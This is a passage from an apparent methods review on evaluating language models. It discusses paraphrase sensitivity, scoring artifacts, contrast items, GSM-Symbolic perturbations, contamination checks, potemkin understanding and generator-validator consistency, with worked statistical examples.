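McNemar's test, which also served to compare option orders, uses only the 34 questions where the result changed. If the rewording made the test neither harder nor easier, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 is

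p = 2 × [sum, for i from 22 to 34, of (34 choose i)] / 2^34 ≈ 0.12

This p-value is above 0.05, so the drop isn't significant. With 34 changes, it would take a split of at least 24 to 10 for the drop to be significant. Kostić and colleagues used the same test on almost 16,000 questions, and even drops of less than two points were significant.

The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 0.7, so a real loss is still quite possible. As with option order, McNemar's test does not detect changes that cancel out.

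To detect those, the evaluator has to compare the 34 changes with the changes between two runs of the same wording. Suppose a second run of the original test differs from the first on 20 questions, with 11 right answers becoming wrong and 9 wrong ones becoming right, and two runs of the reworded test also differ on 20. Then we would expect 20 of the 34 changes from noise, and the rewording accounts for about 14.

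A little algebra shows what the 14 measures. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly is p in the original wording and q in the new one, then:

- two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)
- two runs of the reworded version disagree with probability 2q(1 − q)
- one run of each disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves (p − q)². An excess of 14 could therefore mean that 14 questions went from certainly right to certainly wrong, or the reverse. It could also mean that the model's chance of answering correctly shifted by 50 percentage points on 56 questions, because 56 × 0.5² = 14.

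The same noise inflates the brittleness share. With one run of each version, the 34 changes would give the physics model a brittleness of 18%. Two runs with the same wording would give 11% if they differed on 20 questions.

A single pair of runs gives only a rough estimate, so it is better to run each version at least five times. Averaging the repeated answers also makes smaller differences in score detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this for two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If an evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, a difference has to be about 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 2–4 points. The same method works for one model on two wordings. But averaging can't remove the uncertainty from having only 200 questions, so reducing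 that uncertainty requires more questions.

### When the scoring causes the changes

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it does. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the required form of the answer. They scored the multiple-choice tests both by the probabilities the model gave the options and by having a language model compare the written response with the right answer.

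When Gemma 2 was scored by probabilities on ARC Challenge, its accuracy ranged from chance level (25%) to 90% depending on the template. Changing the option labels does not remove the science knowledge that allows the model to score 90%. When a language model judged Gemma 2's written responses instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

Rankings became more stable too. This table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models, where 1 means identical rankings:

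| Benchmark | Scored by probabilities | Scored by a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, where the original scoring software could recognise equivalent formulas, the correlation across models was 0.96 with either the software or a judge model.

This objection is strong against studies that change the answer format and then score by a fixed rule. It is weaker against studies that reword only the question, because when the instructions and answer format stay the same, a scoring error should affect the original and the paraphrase about equally. Hua and colleagues changed the template around the multiple-choice questions but kept the questions' text, whereas Lunardi and colleagues reworded the questions and kept the template.

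The study's own data also show that some answers really do change. Human annotators graded the responses to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The responses were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest multiple-choice test, that figure was only 52%, so nearly half of the questions had both right and wrong responses. Some of that variation may again be noise, since the study doesn't compare it with repeated runs of one template.

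Restricting the answer can have a similar effect to rigid scoring. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one word to the end of each question and allowed only a one-token reply. Irrelevant words such as "banana" lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59% to 46%. When the models could answer freely, the effects of added words were smaller and mostly not significant. A free answer is easier to recognise as correct and also gives the model room to work out the answer, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

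Scoring errors could also change the result of the physics test. If six of the 22 responses that went from right to wrong gave the right option in a form the software missed, the split would be 16 to 12 and the score would fall by only two points.

### Stable and wrong

A model that always answers "A" is perfectly stable under every paraphrase. Some models in Lunardi and colleagues' study seem to have done something similar. The six lowest-ranked models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, such as 22% on ARC Challenge and 27% on OpenBookQA. Six different models are unlikely to score so similarly by guessing separately, but they would if they all kept choosing the same option number.

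Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. The researchers found this puzzling. Part of the explanation is that a model that repeats one option whatever the question is will be very consistent but score close to chance.

Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.79. This is more encouraging, but the correlation is partly a result of arithmetic. A model that gets 94% of the questions right in each wording has few wrong answers that could differ between wordings, so its consistency must also be high.

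A model can also ignore the question and still score well above chance. The physics model got 42% from the options alone. A model that used only the options would get the same 42% however the evaluator reworded the questions, so its retained share would be 1. A stable misconception also produces the same answers after rewording. A model that has learned that water always boils at 100 °C will choose option B in every version of the boiling-point question.

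Consistency is only worth reporting together with accuracy, for example as the number of questions a model gets right in every wording. Even that number can't distinguish a model that understands the questions from one that recognises the right options without using the questions. To tell these models apart, the evaluator has to change a question so that a different option becomes right.

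## Changing what the question says

An evaluator can change a fact in a question so that a different option becomes right. The result is called a contrast item, and a model that understood the original should change its answer. The evaluator can also delete information needed to answer the question. A model that was using that information should then do much worse.

### A question and its contrast item

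The boiling-point question needs only one change:

> A pot of water boils in the open air at the bottom of a mine far below sea level. How does its boiling point compare with the boiling point at sea level?

The four options stay the same, but the right one is now A, because the air presses harder at the bottom of the mine. The paired score gives credit only when a model gets both versions right:

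paired score = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

Random guessing gets both questions in a pair right one time in 16. A model that looks only at the content of the options can never get both right, and neither can one that always answers that water boils at 100 °C.

Suppose the evaluator writes a contrast item for each of the 200 physics questions:

| | Contrast item right | Contrast item wrong | Total |
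|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 86 | 38 | 124 |
| Original wrong | 22 | 54 | 76 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The model scores 62% on the originals and 54% on the contrast items, but its paired score is 43%. The 38 questions in the top right are worth reading. If the model had picked among the three wrong options at random, it would have repeated its original answer on about 13 of them. If it repeated that answer on 27, it often failed to respond to the change.

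A model that answers correctly about cooking on a mountain but not in a mine could be relying on a shortcut, or it could have learned only the familiar case. People write far more about cooking on mountains than in mines. A model that has learned only about mountains has learned something true, though less than the question was meant to test.

### Contrast sets and CheckList

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast items for ten language datasets. In one original item, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once" NASA picked her. The contrast item changes "once" to "before", which reverses the order of events. The edits are small so that any clues in the original wording stay in place while the right answer changes. Gardner and colleagues advise against testing edits on a model while writing them,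 because the items would then target that model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an item took one to three minutes to write.

They tested a leading model of the time on each dataset. On four datasets they also tested themselves, using items that other members of the team had written:

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, contrast | People, original | People, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
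| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against claims) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On IMDb, people did almost as well on the contrast items as on the originals, so harder items are unlikely to explain the model's loss. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, so some of the model's 15.1-point loss probably came from harder items.

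Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every contrast item right. They tested a program that works out the grammar of sentences on pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the last four words belong with "talks", and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where the last three belong with "demanded". The program scored 95.7% on a standard grammar test but got both sentences right in only 17.3% of the pairs. Guessing at random between the two readings for each sentence would give 25%. The program seems to have mostly made the same choice for both sentences in a pair.

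Consistency scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable, because larger contrast sets are harder to get entirely right. A high score is also weaker evidence than a low one. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model hasn't learned a distinction but can't confirm that it has, since nobody can write every possible variation.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that combines contrast items and paraphrases in one scheme borrowed from software testing. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple questions about one ability. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as a paraphrase. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Racharak and colleagues (2025) report in *Test It Before You Trust It* that CheckList exposed weaknesses in how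 commercial systems handled negation.

Directional tests don't need an answer key. An evaluator could ask a model for the boiling point of water at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 metres and check only that each answer is lower than the last. A model could pass with three wrong temperatures, so this tests whether it has learned the relation between altitude and boiling point, not whether it knows the values.

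### New numbers in old problems

Software can make variations in bulk when the answer follows from a calculation. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in the blanks 50 times gave 5,000 problems. In a further version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. For example, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five. These are the scores of four of the 25 models, in per cent:

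| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate solution steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. They also note how much a model's score varied between the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B.

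Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reply that we should expect such variation. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, more than the 3.0 measured for Gemma. When they tested each model's change in score separately, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems and one did better.

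Even those four results call for caution. Two of them are for the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, whose published scores on the new problems are identical, to the decimal, to those of the chat versions. One set of results may have been copied into both rows.

The new problems also used larger numbers, which made them harder in a way that has little to do with reasoning. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that addition errors from the larger numbers alone would lower the small model Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points. Its score across the whole test actually fell by 5.9 points.

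Mirzadeh and colleagues responded that their own significance test supports the drop for most models, but they accepted that the results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions. However, the critics' test treats the original and new problems as unrelated, which makes real drops harder to detect. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and allowed for some templates being harder than others. Before any correction for testing 20 models, eight showed a significant change, but four of those changes were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers in the problems.

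Długosz and colleagues then looked for causes by changing the solved examples in the prompt. Phi-2's drop was no longer statistically significant when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculations, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused the drop. For Gemma 2B, listing the known quantities at the start of each example was enough to remove the significance, so this model may have been matching numbers to the wrong quantities. For Gemma 2 9B and the maths model Mathstral, they found no better explanation than learned patterns. These diagnoses are tentative, because a drop can lose significance without disappearing.

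### How newer models do

Newer models lose very little when only names and numbers change. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered GSM8K problems. The model scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the altered versions, with 18 answers going from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives p = 0.01 for this difference, but that overstates the evidence because many pairs share a template.

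The irrelevant clauses are more contentious. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release the problems containing them, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new set of 945, with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. On these, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell about as much as that of models in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and passed only 117. In one that failed, officials later confirmed three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the points total. On the 117 problems that passed, the three models' accuracy fell by at most two points, and none of the drops was significant.

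GPT-4o dates from 2024, so better models can't be the main reason for the change. Much of the original drop may have come from models using information that a reasonable reader would also have used. But a model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have kept those that models easily ignore. When Opus checked the clauses instead, it kept 36% of them, and the losses were still not significant. Mistakes on the kiwi problem are harder to excuse, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

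School maths problems no longer distinguish strong models, even when the numbers are changed. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) uses competition problems and makes two kinds of change to them: simple changes, which leave the method of solution intact, and hard changes, which make the original method fail. In a physics problem about a falling stone, changing the height would be a simple change, and attaching a parachute would be a hard one. A model that has memorised the method can solve the problem after a simple change but fail after a hard one. Hard changes also require more skill, though, so a lower score isn't by itself a sign of memorisation. Even new numbers can change how much skill a problem requires because, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes, they change its mathematical constraints.

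### Deleting the words that matter

Removing the nouns from "Two dogs are running through a field" leaves "Two are running through a". Few people could say whether this fragment entails another sentence with its nouns missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models and RoBERTa, a small older model that they trained on MultiNLI's training examples, on sentences with such deletions. The table gives the retained share, R, as a percentage. The scores are corrected for drift towards one label, except those of RoBERTa, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7.

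| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 |

Every model that answered directly kept more of its score on MultiNLI than on ANLI, whose makers tried to exclude shortcuts. (The ANLI figure for RoBERTa comes from a larger version.) Model size made little difference. The two OLMo models, trained on the same data, kept almost the same share of their scores on MultiNLI, even though the larger one scored 10 points higher on intact ANLI items.

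Grok 4.7 is the exception, but the evidence for this is weak because it answered only 400 items per task and its scores are not corrected for drift. That correction more than doubled DeepSeek's retained share on MultiNLI, so similar drift in Grok could make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Looking for the test in the training data

The models might also have recognised the damaged MultiNLI items from memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

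When asked to restore one hidden word in each item, Qwen3.8-27B restored 43–70% of the words exactly on tasks with two sentences. It copied most of these words from the other sentence, so the rate overstates how much it remembered. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35% and was about the same for ANLI as for MultiNLI.

The next indicator, Min-K%++, measures the probability a model assigns to the least likely tokens in a text. Unusually high values suggest that the model was trained on the text. OLMo 3 32B had its highest values on the first two parts of ANLI, not on MultiNLI.

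For the third check, they searched the OLMo models' published training data for exact 13-word matches. They found 72% and 71% of the Wikipedia premises in those two parts of ANLI, but only 21% of MultiNLI's premises. They found 1–4% of the long hypotheses in both datasets. Familiar text therefore can't explain why models did better on MultiNLI.

Scores also fell about as much on items whose premises were in the training data as on other items. Seven of 80 comparisons showed significant differences, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. This is limited evidence against memorisation, because a premise alone doesn't reveal the label. Too few items had hypotheses in the training data to make the same comparison for them.

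Searches for exact text also miss altered copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which training on approximate copies of test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean examples from the same domain. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) say that some developers may paraphrase test questions to avoid detection. They also found that a model's written reasoning can hide memorisation, and they propose removing the reasoning to see whether the model still gives the answer.

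### New items, with and without clues

Writing new questions avoids the search. It also helps distinguish memorisation from the use of shortcuts, if some of the new questions contain the old clues and others don't. A model that relied on memory should lose its advantage on both kinds, while a model that relied on shortcuts should lose it only where the clues are missing.

For their new items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from recent Wikipedia text and had two other language models write the hypotheses. One set of instructions followed MultiNLI's, and the other ruled out MultiNLI's best-known clues. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of those written without clues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept 368 whose labels matched the intended ones. Of these, 168 were in MultiNLI's style, 148 were written without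 clues, and 52 paired sentences from different versions of the same article.

When the researchers deleted the nouns, the eight models kept 50–75% of their above-chance score on the items in MultiNLI's style and 37–57% on the items without clues. Each model kept more on the MultiNLI-style items, as the shortcut explanation predicts. The researchers then deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never". All seven models they tested this way kept less on the MultiNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the items without clues (62–74%).

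A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses led to the same conclusion. On the new items in MultiNLI's style, removing the nouns lowered the models' scores by 11–28 points less for items the classifier had labelled correctly than for the others. The difference was significant for seven of the eight models, including Grok, so reasoning didn't stop that model from using clues.

On MultiNLI itself, this pattern was clear only in the two OLMo models and Qwen. GPT-4o showed the opposite when the nouns were missing. The models accessed through a company's interface can evidently use such clues, but they may also have memorised the original items. The two kinds of new items differ in length as well as clues, since the hypotheses without clues are longer. Most items also have a label from only one volunteer.

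### A kept score can describe the test

A model can also keep its score because it already knows the subject. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from BioASQ's yes/no questions about biomedicine, and five models still kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, measured by AUC. The wording of the questions gave few clues to the answers, so the models were probably relying on what they already knew. The same models kept 26–51% on MultiNLI without the premises.

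Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness to such deletions is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model. This seems right for MultiNLI. With no words deleted, the same models correctly answered 93–98% of the new items without clues, so they could draw the inferences without the usual clues. A model can therefore keep much of its score on damaged MultiNLI items and still be able to do the task properly. The retained score does show that a model can get credit on MultiNLI without being able to do the task.

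An evaluator can apply the same design to the physics test by writing 200 new questions with the same clues as the originals, such as a right option that shares one half with each of two other options, and 200 with balanced options. Suppose the model scores 61% on the first set and 48% on the second. The first score is close to the original 62%, which gives no sign of memorisation, but the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the test could miss a modest effect. The 13-point gap between the new sets is statistically significant. If people who know physics find the two sets equally difficult, the gap suggests that the model used the clues. With only 100 questions in each set, the same gap would not have been significant.

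## Testing one concept through several tasks

A contrast item changes the facts but keeps the task the same. A model can handle it and still fail when it has to use the concept in another way. To check for this, an evaluator can ask the model to define a concept, recognise an example, produce one and edit one. For the concept of a boiling point, the tasks could be:

| Task | Instruction | A right response |
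|---|---|---|
| Define | Define "boiling point". | The temperature at which the pressure of a liquid's vapour equals the pressure around it |
| Classify | Water in a sealed pot is at 100 °C and twice normal air pressure. Is it at its boiling point? | No |
| Generate | Describe water boiling below 100 °C, without a mountain. | Water in a chamber after a pump has removed most of the air |
| Edit | A cook at sea level boils water in an open pot. Change one thing so that it boils at a higher temperature. | The cook uses a pressure cooker |

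### Counting failures after a correct definition

The evaluator grades the definitions first and sets aside any concept that the model defined wrongly. For each of the other tasks, the result is

failure rate = wrong answers on correctly defined concepts / all answers on correctly defined concepts

Suppose the physics test covers 20 concepts and the model defines 18 of them correctly. It then judges ten situations for each of those 18, half of them real examples of the concept, and gets 45 of the 180 wrong. Its failure rate is 25%, compared with 50% for guessing.

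That seems like a high error rate for a model that knows the definitions, but people make mistakes too. If students who had given correct definitions misjudged 15% of the same situations, only the other 10 points would set the model apart from them. If the model also misjudged about a quarter of the situations for the two concepts it defined wrongly, its definitions would be little evidence of whether it could use a concept, though 20 situations are too few to be sure.

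### Why exams work for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use this kind of test in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* to question whether exams written for people can measure understanding in models. An exam contains only a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject. They argue that this is enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of structured ways. Someone who believes the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

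Their formal version starts with X, the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. It then defines three terms:

- An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have.
- A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts that is enough to test a person. If f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.
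- A model has potemkin understanding if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S but f ≠ f*. Each text on which f and f* differ is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

Suppose people could interpret "haiku" in only three ways: as a 5-7-5 poem, as a 5-8-5 poem, or as any poem of three short lines. A single 5-8-5 poem about a train would then be a keystone set, because only people with the correct interpretation would reject it. A model that took a haiku to be any short poem about nature would also reject it and pass, but that model would wrongly reject a 5-7-5 poem about a train.

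Keystones are therefore valid tests for models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. One reason to doubt this is that models have some unusual gaps, such as failing to reverse a fact they learned in training. The claim about people has some support, since students who hadn't learned otherwise almost always fell for the same misconception on the physics test about light.

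But besides structured errors, the argument requires a definition to be a keystone, meaning that nobody can state it correctly without being able to use the concept. Many students can recite Newton's third law and still think that when a lorry hits a car, the lorry pushes harder on the car than the car does on the lorry. The formal definition of understanding is also strict, because a single slip, such as miscounting the syllables of one poem, makes f differ from f*.

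### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

In the classification task, models judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. The researchers wrote the literary examples or took them from recent poetry competitions, and economics PhD students wrote the games. The examples of biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

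In the generation task, models had to produce an example under extra constraints, such as one about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". In the editing task, they had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. The researchers graded the definitions and the literary answers themselves. They used software to grade the answers about games and hired psychologists to grade those about biases.

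The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On those concepts, their "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

The models misjudged about 27% of the examples in the classification task. The reported rate is 55% because the researchers double the share of errors, so that guessing, which would get 50% wrong, gives a rate of 1. This rate is 1 minus the rescaled score used for the physics test.

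The researchers doubled only the classification figures, so halving all three rates would wrongly put generating and editing at 20%. The detailed results confirm this. Each model generated one example for each of the nine game-theory concepts, and GPT-4o's rate was 0.78, or seven failures out of nine. If that figure were a doubled one, GPT-4o would have failed three and a half times, which is impossible.

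With the doubling removed, the average failure rates of the seven models are:

| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were much better at classifying games than at generating them, but the reverse was true for biases. A general inability to apply definitions can't easily explain both results. When illustrating a bias, the models could choose a clear-cut story, but when classifying biases, they had to judge whatever messy Reddit posts they were given. The games they generated had to meet exact numerical conditions.

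These rates are also close to plain error rates. Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, so excluding those concepts removed little data. The models' training data presumably includes many definitions of "haiku" and "Nash equilibrium", so defining them is easy.

### What else could explain the failures

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. To address the worry that the tasks are too hard, they show mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. For example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then correctly labels them as not rhyming. The example is convincing, but we can't tell from selected examples how often people would fail the rest of the test.

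Assuming that people would do well on these tasks is risky. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examines a claim that models understand simple statements less well than people do. It argues that the earlier comparison overestimated people and underestimated models.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one of the Reddit posts, a man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and guards her phone. Three psychologists had to decide whether he shows naive cynicism, the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Their majority view became the right answer, and the study doesn't report how often they agreed. But leaving out the psychology domain lowers the average classification error only to about 24%, so these labels can't explain most of the failures.

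The extra constraints are a bigger problem for the generation results. A model could write a good paradox and still fail for leaving out the word "gravity". One game-theory constraint requires a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, even across players. Read literally, this is impossible, because both players in a symmetric game get the same payoff for the same move against the same opposing move, so every payoff appears at least twice. This could have affected at most one of each model's nine games, but a trial run with people would probably have caught it.

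Mancoridis and colleagues tested the objection that one definition is too little to count as a keystone. In a simulation, they also required correct answers to several classification questions. They then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions about the same concept, and found only modest gains. However, a model had to get all ten right, which a model with a 90% chance on each question would do only 35% of the time.

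Even so, a model that misjudges a fifth of the examples in game theory, where the labels are fairly objective, can't use the concepts as reliably as its definitions suggest. But without results from people, the study can't show that this pattern is specific to models, and the argument about exams depends on that.

### When a model grades its own examples

A model could fail these tasks because it consistently misinterprets the concept, like the person who writes 5-8-5 haikus, or because its answers conflict with one another. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether its own text was an example.

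The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which a model disagrees with itself. It averaged 0.22, so the models disagreed with themselves about 11% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly more disagreement than coin tosses would produce.

A second procedure needs no human labels and works for any subject. If a model answers an MMLU question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and makes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers. Rejecting an original answer or accepting an altered one counts as disagreement. The average disagreement was about 31%, reported as a rate of 0.62 after doubling.

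In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, in which the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. Claude answered that the two were third cousins, which is right because they share great-great-grandparents. But when it graded this answer, it marked it wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the 0.62 a lower bound because a model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake in either the answer or the grade, while a wrong answer it approves goes uncounted. They are right about the uncounted mistakes, but some of the counted ones may have nothing to do with the concept. The grading instructions require the reasoning to be completely correct too, so a small slip is enough for a rejection. The model may also fail to put a real error into the altered version, in which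 case accepting that version would be correct but would count as a disagreement.

The figure also combines the errors of two steps. If answers are wrong with probability a, and grades are wrong independently with probability b, then for the original answers

disagreement = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

When a and b are both 19%, the disagreement rate is 31%. This is a lower bound on how often at least one step goes wrong (34%), but not on how often the model answers wrongly (19%). The doubled figure, 62%, is not a lower bound on either.

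A model's general tendency to approve or reject also affects the rate. A model that approved everything would disagree with itself on half of the items, giving a rate of 1, however well it knew the subject. The results should therefore report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) gives an example of such a tendency in newer models. It tests models on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a false version of each, made by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. Most of the models, including GPT-5.2, detected false definitions well but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient, often noticing a problem but accepting the definition anyway. The prompt has a place for the definition but none for the term, so models may not have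 known what some of the texts were meant to define, which would make rejecting those texts less surprising.

The two self-grading measures also rank the models differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash had low incoherence (0.09) but the highest rate on the second procedure (0.86), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had high incoherence (0.61) and the lowest rate (0.36). Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.36. It should be clearly positive if both measured how well a model grasps concepts.

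### Generators and validators

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues had already studied this kind of self-contradiction in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (2023). In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when they asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when they asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They call the first kind of query a generator and the second a validator.

A model that always validates its own answers would look perfectly consistent. To prevent this, Li and colleagues randomly ask the generator for either a correct answer (r = 1) or an incorrect one (r = −1). The validator's verdict v is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False", and the generator and validator count as consistent only if v = r. In other tasks, the validator chooses between two texts in random order. Either way, a validator that ignores the content will be consistent about half the time.

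GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases on average. Its consistency was about 95% on general-knowledge questions and on rewriting a sentence in another style. It was only 52%, barely above chance, when GPT-4 had to write in line with a persona's beliefs despite a conflicting task and then identify the persona.

Training can raise consistency. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers and verdicts from Alpaca 30B, an open model, trained it on only the consistent pairs, and repeated the process. After three rounds, its average consistency had risen from 65% to 94%, and both its answers and its verdicts had generally improved.

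The exception shows why consistency can't replace an answer key. One task was to change a single number in an equation to reach a given result. Between the first and third rounds of training, consistency on this task rose from 82% to 97%, while the share of correct generated answers fell from 63% to 48%.

### Why producing can be easier than judging

With multiple-choice questions, models usually find it harder to produce an answer than to pick one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that the reverse holds for open-ended work, at least in comparison with people. Let g be performance at generating and u performance at understanding on a task t. The hypothesis is

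if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large gap. In words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand noticeably more.

The study measures understanding in two ways. In one, the selective test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people chose the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at generating answers but did worse than people at choosing them. The gap grew when the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4 always found the right summary of a news article among easy alternatives, but only 19% of the time among hard ones.

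In the interrogative test, models answered questions about texts they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design. The researchers assumed that people could answer such questions about their own writing, but they did test people on the models' texts. People did better than the models that had written them.

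This comparison includes human results, which the work on potemkins lacks. Its measure of human writing is weaker because crowd workers judged the datasets' reference answers, which people had written for other purposes. Both models are also very old now.

A gap between producing and judging examples doesn't necessarily mean that a model is confused, since it can choose an easy example to write but has to judge whichever ones it is given. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that when a question has many right answers, they share the generator's probability, so a low probability for one answer doesn't mean that the model would judge it wrong. Consistency then requires only that the validator accept every answer the generator produces.

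### Newer models

The potemkin rates come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), ran 12 self-consistency tests covering 491 concepts on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It did not repeat the comparison between defining a concept and applying it.

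Two of their tests resemble the earlier incoherence test. Models agreed that their own examples were valid 94% of the time and that their own non-examples were invalid 83% of the time. The average disagreement is about 11%, the same as in the earlier study. This is weak evidence that models haven't improved, because the concepts were different and the models had to avoid textbook examples. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, was the least coherent model in the first but close to perfect on several tests of examples and properties in the second, so the test design evidently matters a great deal.

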